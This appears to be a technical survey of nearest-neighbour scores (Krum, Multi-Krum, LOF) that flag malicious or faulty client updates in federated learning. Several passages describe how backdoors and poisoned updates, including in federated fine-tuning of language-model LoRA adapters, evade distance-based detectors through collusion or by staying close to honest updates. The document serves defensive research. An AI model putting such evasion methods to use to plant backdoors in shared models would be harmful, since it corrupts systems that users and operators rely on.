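# Nearest-Neighbour Density Scores for Flagging Anomalous Model Updates in Distributed Training

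## What the server sees and what a suspicion score must do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the devices or organisations that hold it. These participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or company sites. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates. The server never receives the data, so it cannot directly check that a client trained honestly, or at all, but it can compare the updates with one another. A nearest-neighbour density score measures how far each update lies from the ones most similar to it, and the server treats the most isolated updates as suspect.

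### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave federated learning its name and its standard procedure. In each round of training, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client trains the model for a while on its local data and returns the result. The server then averages the results, weighting each in proportion to the client's number of training examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

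It is easier to work with differences than with whole models. If the server sent out the model w and client i returned w_i, the client's update is u_i = w_i − w, a vector of d numbers, one for each adjustable parameter. Even one of the small networks in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues had 199,210 parameters. With n updates in a round, and weights α_i that sum to one, the new model is

w_new = w + α_1 u_1 + α_2 u_2 + … + α_n u_n.

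McMahan and colleagues mentioned that some clients may send corrupted updates, but left the problem outside the scope of their work. A plain average offers no protection against such updates. For example, if five clients of equal weight train a model with a single parameter and send honest updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the average is 1.0. The first client can move the average to −10 by sending −54.2, because the other four updates sum to 4.2 and the total must be −50. It could reach any other target the same way. If it held half the total weight and the other four shared the rest equally, it would need to send only −21.05 to bring the average to −10.

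Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates by a fixed weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero, one client can force any result it likes. To do so, the client subtracts the others' weighted updates from its target, divides by its own weight and sends the result. This requires knowing the other updates, but a client that doesn't know them can still ruin the average by sending a very large update.

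### Who sends bad updates, and what they know

Many odd updates have innocent causes, though they can still do a lot of harm. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, lists bugs in data processing, noisy labels and unreliable clients, and describes such failures as generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. *ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) adds broken devices, transmission errors and faulty image acquisition. Its experiments used microscope images of tissue, and some of the simulated honest clients trained on images with stray blood cells or grease spots. The researchers chose artefacts strong enough to affect the shared model's performance by 50 to 60%, while the random noise added by their simulated attackers affected it by 20 to 30%.

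Researchers divide deliberate attacks into untargeted ones, which aim to reduce the model's accuracy in general, and targeted ones, which change its behaviour on a few inputs and leave the rest alone. Sign flipping is a simple untargeted attack in which the client multiplies its update by a negative number, pushing the model backwards. The usual targeted attack is a backdoor. The survey's example is an image classifier that works normally except that it labels a green car "bird" when the car carries a small visual mark. A flipped update lands far from the honest ones, but a backdoored update can match them in nearly every respect, which makes it harder for a distance-based score to detect. The survey cites experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues in which controlling 10% of the devices was enough to plant a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors.

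In the usual threat model, f of the n clients whose updates arrive in a round are malicious and may send anything. Computer scientists call such clients Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that these clients can know the server's rule, see the honest updates and coordinate with each other. Papers differ in how large f can be. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so at most 48 clients in 100 can be malicious. *LoMar* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) allows up to 0.4 malicious clients for every honest one, or a little under 29% of the total. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) requires only an honest majority.

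Collusion between malicious clients changes the problem more than their number does. Suppose that instead of averaging, the server picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. One malicious client sends 100, and its partner sends 25.75, which is the average of all five numbers. The partner's total is about 7,351 and the lowest honest total is about 10,389, so the server picks 25.75. Blanchard and colleagues described this attack and proposed counting only the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours.

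Konstantin and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that malfunctioning clients act independently. They therefore expect their detector to work even when most clients malfunction, since the bad updates would not resemble each other. This assumption is reasonable for broken scanners but hard to defend for attackers, because one person who controls ten clients can easily coordinate them.

How often a client takes part also matters. According to the 2019 survey, when a few thousand phones are sampled per round from hundreds of millions, the same phone is unlikely to appear twice. The server must then judge each update using evidence from a single round. When the clients are a handful of hospitals, each may take part in every round, which gives the server a history to consult but also gives an attacker time to adapt.

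All of this assumes that the server can read individual updates. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that this is possible only without secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal the sum of the updates but hide the individual updates. A server that receives only the sum cannot compare pairs of updates.

### Excluding updates or limiting their influence

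The server can exclude suspicious updates by computing a score for each client, comparing it with a cut-off, and averaging the updates that remain. Li and colleagues express this by multiplying each term of the weighted sum by δ_i, which is 1 for a clean update and 0 for a malicious one. The operator also learns which client to investigate, which may be as useful as the cleaner average. However, every false alarm discards an honest client's update.

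Robust aggregation, by contrast, replaces the average with a rule that a minority of updates cannot shift far, and it does so without flagging any client. The simplest such rule is the median, which for −54.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is 1.0, however low the first number falls. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It monitors the training losses that clients report and gives a client that behaves oddly less weight for several rounds.

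A nearest-neighbour score can be used for robust aggregation or for detection. Krum, the rule from Blanchard and colleagues, uses it for robust aggregation by adopting the update closest to its neighbours as the result of the round. A server can also use the score for detection by dropping the updates with the worst scores and averaging the rest. Robust rules have weaknesses too, so a server that uses one still needs good scores. The 2019 survey reports that Fang and colleagues used model poisoning to get past several of these rules, and that the rules' guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail in federated training. Zhang and colleagues observe that most such rules address attacks on convergence and do not address backdoors.

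### Density as a measure of suspicion

The server rarely has a good enough collection of labelled attacks to train a classifier to recognise more of them, because attackers vary their methods and only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger. It therefore has to rely on the arrangement of the updates themselves. A score that uses only this arrangement is unsupervised, meaning it needs no examples labelled good or bad.

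Density is the number of points per unit of space. A person's tenth-nearest neighbour may live in the same building in a city but several kilometres away on a remote farm. The nearest-neighbour method estimates the density at a point by widening a region around it until the region holds k other points, then dividing the share of points inside by the region's size. With a single parameter, the region is an interval whose length is twice the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The table gives these estimates, with k = 2, for the round in which one client sent −54.2.

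| Update | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| −54.2 | 55.2 | 0.0045 |

The malicious update stands out even though nobody has told the server what an attack looks like. But if the server drops any update whose second-nearest neighbour is more than 0.5 away, an attacker who knows this can send 0.5 and have the update accepted, making the average 0.94 instead of 1.0. A score that misses some attackers can still be useful, because it limits how far their updates can be from the others. A small deviation is harmless with one parameter, but it may not be with hundreds of thousands, since a backdoor may need only small changes.

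The method assumes that honest updates lie near one another and malicious ones do not. *GShield* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly, treating the dominant, high-density cluster of updates as benign. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) gives a formal version for a related task, in which clients jointly calibrate the error margins of a model's predictions. If the honest clients' vectors fall within a small enough radius of a common point, and the malicious clients' vectors are far enough from it, the highest scores belong to exactly the malicious clients. Whether real updates are arranged this way is an empirical question, and *STAR-FL* (2026) assumes the opposite, that poisoned updates resemble each other more than benign ones do.

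Honest updates vary mainly because clients' data differ. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of federated learning, because the data on a phone reflect one user's habits and will not represent the population. Such data are called non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. A client with unusual data can follow the training procedure faithfully and still send an update that lies far from the others.

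*PVBRF-ID* (2026), on intrusion detection across oilfield networks, reports results for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. In runs with no attacker, Multi-Krum rejected 30.0% of honest updates. It accepted 93.5% of updates from the third of sites with the most typical data and 40.7% from the least typical third. Some of the rejections presumably follow from a quota, since Multi-Krum normally discards a preset number of updates even when no one is attacking. But a quota alone would spread rejections evenly across sites, and these fell mostly on sites with atypical data.

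A high score does not identify a cause either. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) attributes outlying clients to poisoning, corrupted local data or extreme drift in what the data represent. Its detector compares clients pairwise in the second round of training, because repeated averaging makes the clients' models more alike and the signal fades in later rounds. It flagged clients with poisoned labels in all five runs and clients with corrupted data in four out of five. This is useful for keeping bad updates out, but little help to an operator deciding whom to ban.

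Perhaps for these reasons, many designs use some trusted information. Zhang and colleagues give the server a small set of clean test data. *GShield* begins with a phase assumed to be free of attackers. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) sets its cut-off beforehand on runs with only benign clients, and the server sees no client labels after that. Konstantin and colleagues object to a trusted opening phase because some clients may have had faulty equipment from the start.

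### From density estimation to update screening

The statistical methods are much older than their use for flagging anomalous model updates. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry showed in 1965 how to estimate a density from the distance to the k-th nearest observation. In 2000 Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander introduced the local outlier factor, or LOF, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

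Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, brought neighbour distances to distributed training in 2017. It assumed that all workers draw their samples from the same distribution, which is generally not true of federated clients. In 2022, LoMar used a kernel density estimate, which gives nearer neighbours more weight. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) lists LOF among the outlier detectors commonly used to drop dishonest clients.

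More recent designs mostly keep the old calculations but change the inputs. Konstantin and colleagues apply a variant of LOF to the angles between models, and Zhang and colleagues apply LOF to differences in the models' outputs. *KeTS* (2025), which criticises defences for often flagging benign updates as outliers, runs a kernel density estimate on trust scores that reflect each client's past contributions. *EnCAgg* (2026) projects the updates down to two dimensions before looking for dense clusters, and sets its distance threshold using the distances between clients already known to be benign.

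## Turning model updates into comparable distances

A nearest-neighbour score takes an n × n table of distances, one for each pair of updates. To fill in the table, the server must choose which numbers represent each client and which formula measures the difference between two clients. If the representation leaves out the part of the model that an attacker changed, no later step can recover that part.

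### Which numbers represent a client

The simplest choice is to compare whole updates, using everything each client sent. But a backdoor may alter only a small share of the parameters, and ordinary variation in all the others counts equally towards the distance.

The server can instead keep only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each output label. The 199,210-parameter network of McMahan and colleagues has two hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs, so its last layer has 2,010 parameters, about 1% of the total. Splitting that layer by label, as LoMar does, gives ten blocks of 201 parameters. A client that relabels 1s as 7s most directly changes the blocks for those two labels, and the change is easier to see there than among all 199,210 parameters. However, an attacker who knows the server checks only the last layer can leave it alone and plant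 a backdoor in the earlier ones.

It is also hard to know in advance which part of a model to watch. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained backdoor detectors for three families of language model, using four weight matrices from a single layer. The Qwen detector relied most on the value matrix, and the Gemma detector relied mainly on the query and value matrices. The Llama detector relied least on the value matrix and mainly on the other three.

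Another option is to project the updates to fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis does this by keeping only the coordinates along the directions in which the updates vary most. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) used it to reduce the updates of 20 clients training a digit classifier to five numbers each. Twenty points span at most 19 dimensions, so 19 numbers would have preserved every Euclidean distance exactly, however large the model. Keeping five discards whatever lies in the other 14 directions. A subtle backdoor could well lie there, because a few very large updates can determine which directions are kept. With 48% of clients malicious, the shared model reached 92.5% accuracy, against 84.4% under plain averaging. But the system also tested each client's model on data held by the server, so it is unclear how much the projection contributed.

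A random projection uses directions chosen independently of the updates, so large updates don't affect the choice. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix with m rows. This preserves squared distances on average, with a typical error of √(2/m), or about 4.5% for m = 1,000. The server must keep the matrix secret until the updates arrive, because an attacker who knew it could choose a change that the projection removes entirely.

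Finally, the server can run each client's model on a set of probe inputs and compare the outputs instead of the parameters. This measures behaviour directly, but it requires suitable inputs and one model evaluation per client per input. It also reveals a backdoor only indirectly, because the server does not know the trigger and so cannot include it in the probes.

### Euclidean, cosine and Pearson distance

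For two vectors u and v, the Euclidean distance is ‖u − v‖, the length of their difference. The cosine distance is 1 − u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which depends only on the angle between them and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Pearson distance is the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. The table compares an honest update (1, 0) with four others.

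| Other update | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly different data: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Honest, trained for longer: (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Malicious, scaled up: (10, 0) | 9.00 | 0 |
| Malicious, short and at a right angle: (0, 0.2) | 1.02 | 1 |

Cosine distance cannot detect the scaled-up update, although that update shifts the average ten times as much as the honest one. Euclidean distance detects it easily, but gives almost the same distance for the short malicious update as for the update from the honest client that trained for longer. Update length dominates Euclidean distance, and honest updates vary in length with the amount of local training.

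One solution is to combine several measures. Ding, Yang and Huang's *FedDLAD* mentions a 2023 detector, MultiMetrics, that uses Euclidean distance, cosine distance and Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Another solution is to scale every update to length 1 before comparing and averaging. The scaling attack then fails, and Euclidean and cosine distance identify the same nearest neighbours, because the squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors is twice their cosine distance.

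The distances also depend on whether the server compares updates or complete models. Ding and colleagues compute cosine distances between the models that clients return, each of which is the shared starting model w plus that client's update. Suppose that w has length 100 and two clients send opposite updates of length 1, at right angles to w. The cosine distance between the updates is 2, the maximum, but between the models it is only about 0.0002. For small updates, the cosine distance between models is roughly proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between the updates, ignoring any components parallel to w. Scaling up an update can therefore change the cosine distance between models, but not the cosine distance between updates.

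Pearson distance adds little for raw updates, whose entries usually average close to zero. It is useless in two dimensions, where the distance is always 0 or 2 if each vector has two unequal entries. It works better on lists of measurements that may share an irrelevant offset or scale, such as comparisons between a model's outputs.

### Comparing clients by their models' outputs

Zhang and colleagues describe each client by a representational dissimilarity matrix, which records how differently the client's model responds to each pair of inputs. The server draws 100 clean test inputs from each class. With ten classes, it runs every client's model on the same 1,000 inputs and collects one output vector for each. It then computes the cosine distance between every two of a client's output vectors, filling a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so the server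 keeps only the 499,500 entries above the diagonal. (The paper's formula gives 498,500 because it subtracts the diagonal from a count that already excludes it.) The distance between two clients is the Pearson distance between their lists of entries.

Suppose there are only three probe inputs, and so three pairs. One honest client's model gives distances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, meaning that it represents the first two inputs as similar and the third as different. Another honest client's model gives 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The second list is the first with 0.1 added to each distance, so the Pearson distance between them is 0. A malicious client whose model groups the second and third inputs together might give 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, which is at a Pearson distance of about 1.13 from both.

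Each comparison starts within a single model, so rotating that model's output vectors does not change the result. In principle, the server can also compare models with different architectures. The matrix contains more information than an error rate, since a backdoored model can label every clean input correctly and still arrange the classes unusually. Attackers who keep their parameters close to those of honest clients may still produce an unusual matrix, and Zhang and colleagues' detector caught the attackers who tried this.

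The main drawback is that the server needs clean data to use as probes. In the experiments, the probes came from the test portions of the same public datasets that supplied the clients' training data. A server coordinating hospitals may have no comparable data. Ding and colleagues object to a similar requirement in FLTrust, a defence that compares each update with one trained on the server's own data. They argue that the requirement may conflict with the privacy aims of federated learning, and that the defence fails when the server's data differ substantially from the clients'. Zhang and colleagues found that detection improved with the number of probes before levelling off, and chose 100 per class as a compromise between accuracy and speed.

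### Why honest updates can all seem equally far apart

In a space with many dimensions, random differences tend to add up to nearly the same total for every pair of points, an effect known as distance concentration. Suppose that each honest update is a common vector g plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Subtracting one update from another removes g and leaves noise with variance 2σ² in each coordinate. The square of each difference has mean 2σ² and variance 8σ⁴. Summing over d coordinates gives

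mean of ‖u_i − u_j‖² = 2dσ²

standard deviation of ‖u_i − u_j‖² = √(8dσ⁴) = 2σ²√(2d).

If honest updates differ only by independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two of them has a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its mean. This is 100% of the mean for d = 2, 14% for d = 100 and about 0.14% for d = 1,000,000. With a million parameters, all honest updates are almost equally far apart, and which ones are nearest neighbours is a matter of chance.

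Cosine distance has the same problem. With σ = 1 and d = 1,000,000, the noise in each update has a length of about 1,000. If g has length 100, the typical cosine distance between two honest updates is 0.99, so they are almost at right angles even though both contain g.

A consistent shift can still be detectable under these assumptions. If a client adds a fixed vector of length a to an otherwise honest update, its expected squared distance from every other client's update grows by a². For σ = 1 and d = 1,000,000, three standard deviations of the squared distance is about 8,500, so a shift of length 92 would be noticeable. However, an attacker who also leaves out the noise can hide a much larger shift.

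The calculation also assumes that every client's update is equally noisy. If the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, a client with a quarter of the usual data has a variance of 4σ². Its expected squared distance from a typical client is then 5dσ² instead of 2dσ². Because squared distances concentrate tightly around their expected values, a plain distance score would flag the client round after round for having little data.

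### Hubs and antihubs

Small differences in distance can also make neighbour lists very uneven. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a dataset appeared among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but in high dimensions a few points (hubs) appear in very many lists, while others (antihubs) appear in few or none.

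The researchers drew 10,000 points from a normal distribution and set k = 5. They measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few counts are very large. With Euclidean distance, the skewness was 0.118 in three dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

Hubs are the points closest to the centre of the data. They are nearer to everything else in any number of dimensions, but for normally distributed data this advantage provably keeps growing once the dimension is large enough. Very few points lie near the centre of a high-dimensional distribution, so hubs occupy regions of low density even though they are close to many other points. Nearest-neighbour scores treat closeness to neighbours as a sign of high density, and hubs make that sign less reliable.

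Antihubs cause a more practical problem because they lie far from the centre and have large distances to their k-th nearest neighbour, which a simple outlier score uses to identify anomalies. *GICDM* (2026) reports that measures of both hubs and antihubs increase with dimension for Gaussian data. Even a round with no malicious clients can therefore contain updates that appear isolated. Hubs also matter for scores that compare an update with its neighbours, because a single, possibly malicious, update that appears in many neighbour lists affects many scores.

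The number of parameters exaggerates the problem, because real data have far fewer independent ways of varying (their intrinsic dimension) than coordinates. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. A dataset of spoken letters had 617 features but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14, and a skewness of 1.1. Shuffling each feature separately, which destroyed the relationships between features, raised the skewness to 6.5. Model updates probably have a similar structure, so the Gaussian figures are likely to overstate the effect. For the same reason, a projection helps little unless it goes below the intrinsic dimension, where it starts to discard real differences.

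Scaling vectors to unit length sometimes reduces hubness. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) found that it cut the skewness for normally distributed data from 11.62 to 0.37 in the highest dimension tested. Radovanović and colleagues saw the same exception for cosine distance on normal data, but did not expect it in most practical settings. Their set of 2,000 film reviews had a skewness of 8.8 under cosine distance. Hubness is also limited in small federations. With ten clients and k = 5, a client appears in five nearest-neighbour lists on average and in nine at most.

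### Low-rank adapters of language models

Clients that fine-tune a large language model together often compress their updates with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and expresses the change to each weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank r of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Comparing these numbers directly can be misleading. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Beyond Factor Aggregation* that BA = (BQ)(Q⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix Q, so infinitely many pairs describe the same change. They discuss this as a problem for averaging, but it applies equally to distances. If B and A are single numbers, the pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have the product 6, yet the cosine distance between them is 2, the maximum. Honest clients that start a round from the same B and A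 may stay roughly aligned, but a malicious client can choose Q to bring its factors closer to theirs without changing its effect on the model.

The safer approach is to compare the products. This does not require building the full matrices, because the inner product needed for both Euclidean and cosine distance is

⟨B_i A_i, B_j A_j⟩ = trace[(B_iᵀB_j)(A_j A_iᵀ)],

where both brackets are only r × r. *FraQ* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for aggregation, working from a small matrix of inner products without forming the full-size update. For cosine distance, the server should first subtract the product that all clients started from, while for Euclidean distance it cancels. A server that drops the suspicious clients and averages the rest should work with products there too, since averaging the Bs and As separately gives a different result, and *CFLoRA* (2026) notes that this error compounds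 over successive rounds.

It is less clear that such distances separate malicious clients from honest ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested five features of backdoored adapters, including the length of BA. They measured how well each feature ranked backdoored adapters apart from clean ones using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Length alone scored between 0.57 and 0.61. The best feature for each model scored between 0.82 and 0.98 and described either how concentrated the change was or how its entries were distributed. Their detector also learned from labelled examples of finished adapters, which a server rarely has.

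*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested defences during federated fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, with 30% of clients malicious. Safety, measured with a rule-based score, was 90.8 without an attack. Under attack, plain averaging scored 51.7, Multi-Krum 60.2 and FLAME, which uses density-based clustering, 52.5. When the honest clients used a different set of conversations, Multi-Krum scored 46.0, below plain averaging at 49.4. The paper's own classifier, which uses changes to B in the model's first layer, scored between 79 and 92 across its three versions and both sets of conversations.

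The updates therefore contained a usable signal that the distance-based rules missed. However, the classifier had learned from labelled malicious updates. The plots of well-separated clients also used a projection that relies on the labels, so they do not show that an unsupervised score would find the same separation.

Distances are even less useful when attackers spread poisoned data across otherwise honest clients, because if most updates carry the same poison, none of them has to be far from its neighbours. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which poisoning less than 10% of the training data this way produced attack success rates above 85%, despite existing federated defences.

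### Computing cost and secure aggregation

A round with n updates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each distance takes about d multiplications, so the total number of multiplications is of order n²d. For 100 clients and a million parameters, this is about 5 billion, which an ordinary processor can finish in seconds. For 100 full updates to a model with 8 billion parameters, it is about 40 trillion, and storing the updates at two bytes per number takes 1.6 terabytes. Squared distances and inner products are sums over coordinates, so the server can process one block of parameters at a time and keep only the running totals, without holding all the updates in memory. Once it has the table of distances, the time needed for scoring no longer depends on d.

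The size of the dissimilarity matrix depends on the number of probes and does not grow with the model. For ten classes, the matrix has two and a half times as many entries as the 199,210-parameter network has parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with ten clients, the dissimilarity method took 2.06 seconds on handwritten digits, against 0.05 seconds for IRLS, a defence that fits a regression to the parameters. On a larger image network, the dissimilarity method took 5.6 seconds and IRLS took 21.9. With 20 clients and a text classifier, the dissimilarity method took between 20 and 30 seconds, while IRLS and another parameter-based defence ran out of memory.

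Secure aggregation is a more serious obstacle because it hides the individual updates. Kavuri and colleagues describe two protocols that keep updates private while guarding against malicious clients. ELSA divides trust between two servers that must not collude, and SeaFlame aims to reduce communication.

Two servers can compute distances without either seeing an update. Each client splits its update u into a random vector r and the remainder u − r, and sends one part to each server. Each server can subtract one client's part from another's and apply a projection on its own. But the servers have to exchange messages to square the differences, and without a projection, n updates of d numbers each require of order n²d squares. Projecting each update from a million numbers to 1,000 first would cut that work by a factor of 1,000. Comparing model outputs would take far more computation, because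 the servers would have to run every client's network on the probes in this split form. With either method, if the finished table of distances is revealed to the servers, they could still infer which clients are likely to have similar data.

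## Scoring by distance to the nearest neighbours

To score an update, the server finds the k smallest entries in that update's row of the distance table, ignoring the zero distance from the update to itself. These are the distances to its k nearest neighbours, and the server can combine them into one score in several ways.

The k-distance is an update's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The mean distance is the average of its distances to its k nearest neighbours. *The Solar System Notification Alert Processing System (SNAPS)* (2024) uses this average to rank unusual asteroids. The Krum score is the sum of the squares of these distances, with k fixed at n − f − 2. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes Krum in terms of the mean squared distance, which gives the same ranking because k is the same for every update.

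Suppose six clients train a model with one parameter and send the updates 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the server allows for one malicious client, Krum uses 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 neighbours. The table gives all three scores for k = 3.

| Update | k-distance | Mean distance | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.00 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.00 | 14 |
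| 10 | 8 | 7.00 | 149 |

Every score puts 10 well above the rest. The updates 0 and 4 also score worse than those in the middle, but only because they are at the edges of the honest group.

The scores can rank updates differently. An update with neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 6 has a lower mean distance than one with neighbours at 3, 3 and 3 (2.67 against 3), but a higher k-distance (6 against 3) and a higher Krum score (38 against 27). The k-distance ignores how close the nearer neighbours are, which helps if those neighbours come from the same attacker.

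### Why detectors use distances instead of densities

The k-distance also determines the nearest-neighbour estimate of density. With d parameters, the region around an update is a ball whose radius r is the k-distance. If V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 for d = 1 and π for d = 2, the formula for the estimate p is

p = k / (n · V_d · r^d).

In the example, the estimate is 3 / (6 · 2 · 2) = 0.125 for the update with value 1 and about 0.031 for the update with value 10. Dividing by n − 1, the number of other updates, instead of n would raise every estimate by the same factor.

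Within a round, k, n, d and V_d are the same for every update. Only r varies, and a larger r always gives a lower density, so the estimate ranks updates exactly as the k-distance does. The ranking does not depend on d, which is useful because the intrinsic dimension of real updates is hard to determine.

The density value is useless for large models. With d = 1,000,000, a k-distance that is 1% larger lowers the estimate by a factor of 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4321, while double-precision arithmetic overflows at about 10^308. If honest updates differ by independent Gaussian noise, one standard deviation in a single distance is about 0.07% of its length, enough to change the estimate by a factor of e^707 through chance alone. Taking logarithms prevents the overflow but leaves a constant minus d · log r, where r is the k-distance, and this is just the distance on another scale. Practical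 scores therefore use the distances directly.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Before settling on Krum, Blanchard and colleagues considered looking for the most compact group of n − f updates. This resists distant attackers, but with 100 updates and 20 malicious clients there are about 5 × 10^20 groups to check. Krum replaces the search with one score per update:

1. The server calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
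2. For each update, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to the others.
3. It picks the update with the lowest total. If several are tied, it takes the one from the client with the smallest identifier.
4. It applies that single update to the shared model.

Each update has n − 1 others to compare with, so step 2 discards the f + 1 largest distances. At most f of the discarded updates can be malicious, so at least one comes from an honest client. Any malicious update left among an honest client's neighbours is therefore no farther away than the discarded honest one. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum depends on this bound.

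In the example, updates 1, 2 and 3 tie with scores of 6. If the clients are numbered in order, Krum returns 1. The five honest updates average 2 and all six average 3.33, so Krum's result differs from the honest average by 1, and the plain average differs from it by 1.33. Krum removes the malicious update's influence but also discards four of the five honest updates.

Papers differ in how many neighbours they count, which can change the result. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards only the f largest distances, so each update in the example has four neighbours. The scores become 30, 15, 10, 15, 30 and 230, and 2 alone has the lowest score. The server also has to guess f, since it does not know how many clients are malicious. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum with this guess in place of the true number.

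Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scored updates instead of keeping one. With m = 3, it averages 1, 2 and 3 to get 2. *LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes two versions. One scores all the updates once and takes the m with the lowest scores. The other runs Krum, removes the winner, scores the remaining updates again and repeats.

Repeating the selection can give a different answer from scoring once, because each removal leaves fewer neighbours to count. In the example, the repeated version would pick 1, then 3, then 0, with an average of 1.33. Blanchard and colleagues' condition for the repeated version, n − m > 2f + 2, rules out making three picks, since it allows only m = 1 for six clients. They left open whether scoring once is also safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum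 is robust.

Software settings can add to the confusion. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*, part of a federated learning library, uses k for the number of updates to average and sets it to 1 by default, which is equivalent to plain Krum.

The choice between one update and several has a large effect on accuracy. In *FLARE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured 69.6% accuracy for plain averaging and 55.2% for Krum in an attack-free test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Tijani and colleagues trained a small network on the same photographs while two of the ten clients in each round planted a backdoor. Accuracy was 71.4% with Krum and 77.4% with Multi-Krum, which averaged three updates. Plain averaging reached 82.0%, but the backdoor then worked 98% of the time.

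### Krum scores on model outputs

Tijani and colleagues' method keeps the Krum score, but the server compares "fingerprints" of the clients' models instead of the updates themselves. To make a fingerprint, each client starts with ten random-noise images per class and adjusts them until its model responds to them as strongly as possible. It then records the model's average outputs for each class. With ten classes, the fingerprint has 100 numbers, however large the model. The server uses the fingerprints' Krum scores to choose which updates to average.

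The experiments had 100 clients with equally distributed data, 25 of them malicious. In most runs, the server drew ten clients per round, always including exactly two malicious ones. The attacks were two backdoors and two kinds of label change. Over the last ten rounds of each run, neither Krum nor Multi-Krum selected a malicious client, whether they used parameters or fingerprints.

To compare the two inputs more directly, the researchers scored the same updates both ways under one of the backdoors. The AUC ranged from 0.993 to 1.000 for the full updates and from 0.988 to 1.000 for the fingerprints. A random projection of the updates to ten numbers had a lower AUC than the fingerprints in every setting, by 0.017 to 0.285, although it was a tenth of their size.

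The fingerprints therefore preserved almost all the information that Krum needed, at least for attackers who did not try to hide. However, because each client calculates its own fingerprint, a malicious client could easily send an honest-looking one alongside a poisoned update. Tijani and colleagues left such attacks to future work. The server could calculate the fingerprints itself from the updates it receives, but it would then take on the extra computation, which for each client amounted to between 78% and 217% of that in a round of local training.

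### Attacks designed for neighbour distances

Krum did much worse in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the attackers tried to defeat it. One client in ten trained a backdoor while keeping its update close to the average honest update. Under Krum, the backdoor succeeded 98.3% of the time on images of clothing, 100% on CIFAR-10 and 86.7% on images of tissue, compared with 8.3%, 26.7% and 41.6% under plain averaging. Krum made the attack more effective because an attacker whose update is selected controls the whole round, while averaging dilutes that update with nine others.

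Colluding clients can also lower their scores by sending identical updates. Wang and colleagues tested an untargeted version of this attack in which three in ten clients were malicious. Accuracy on the clothing images fell to 6.9% under Krum, below the 10% expected from guessing, but was 59.2% under plain averaging.

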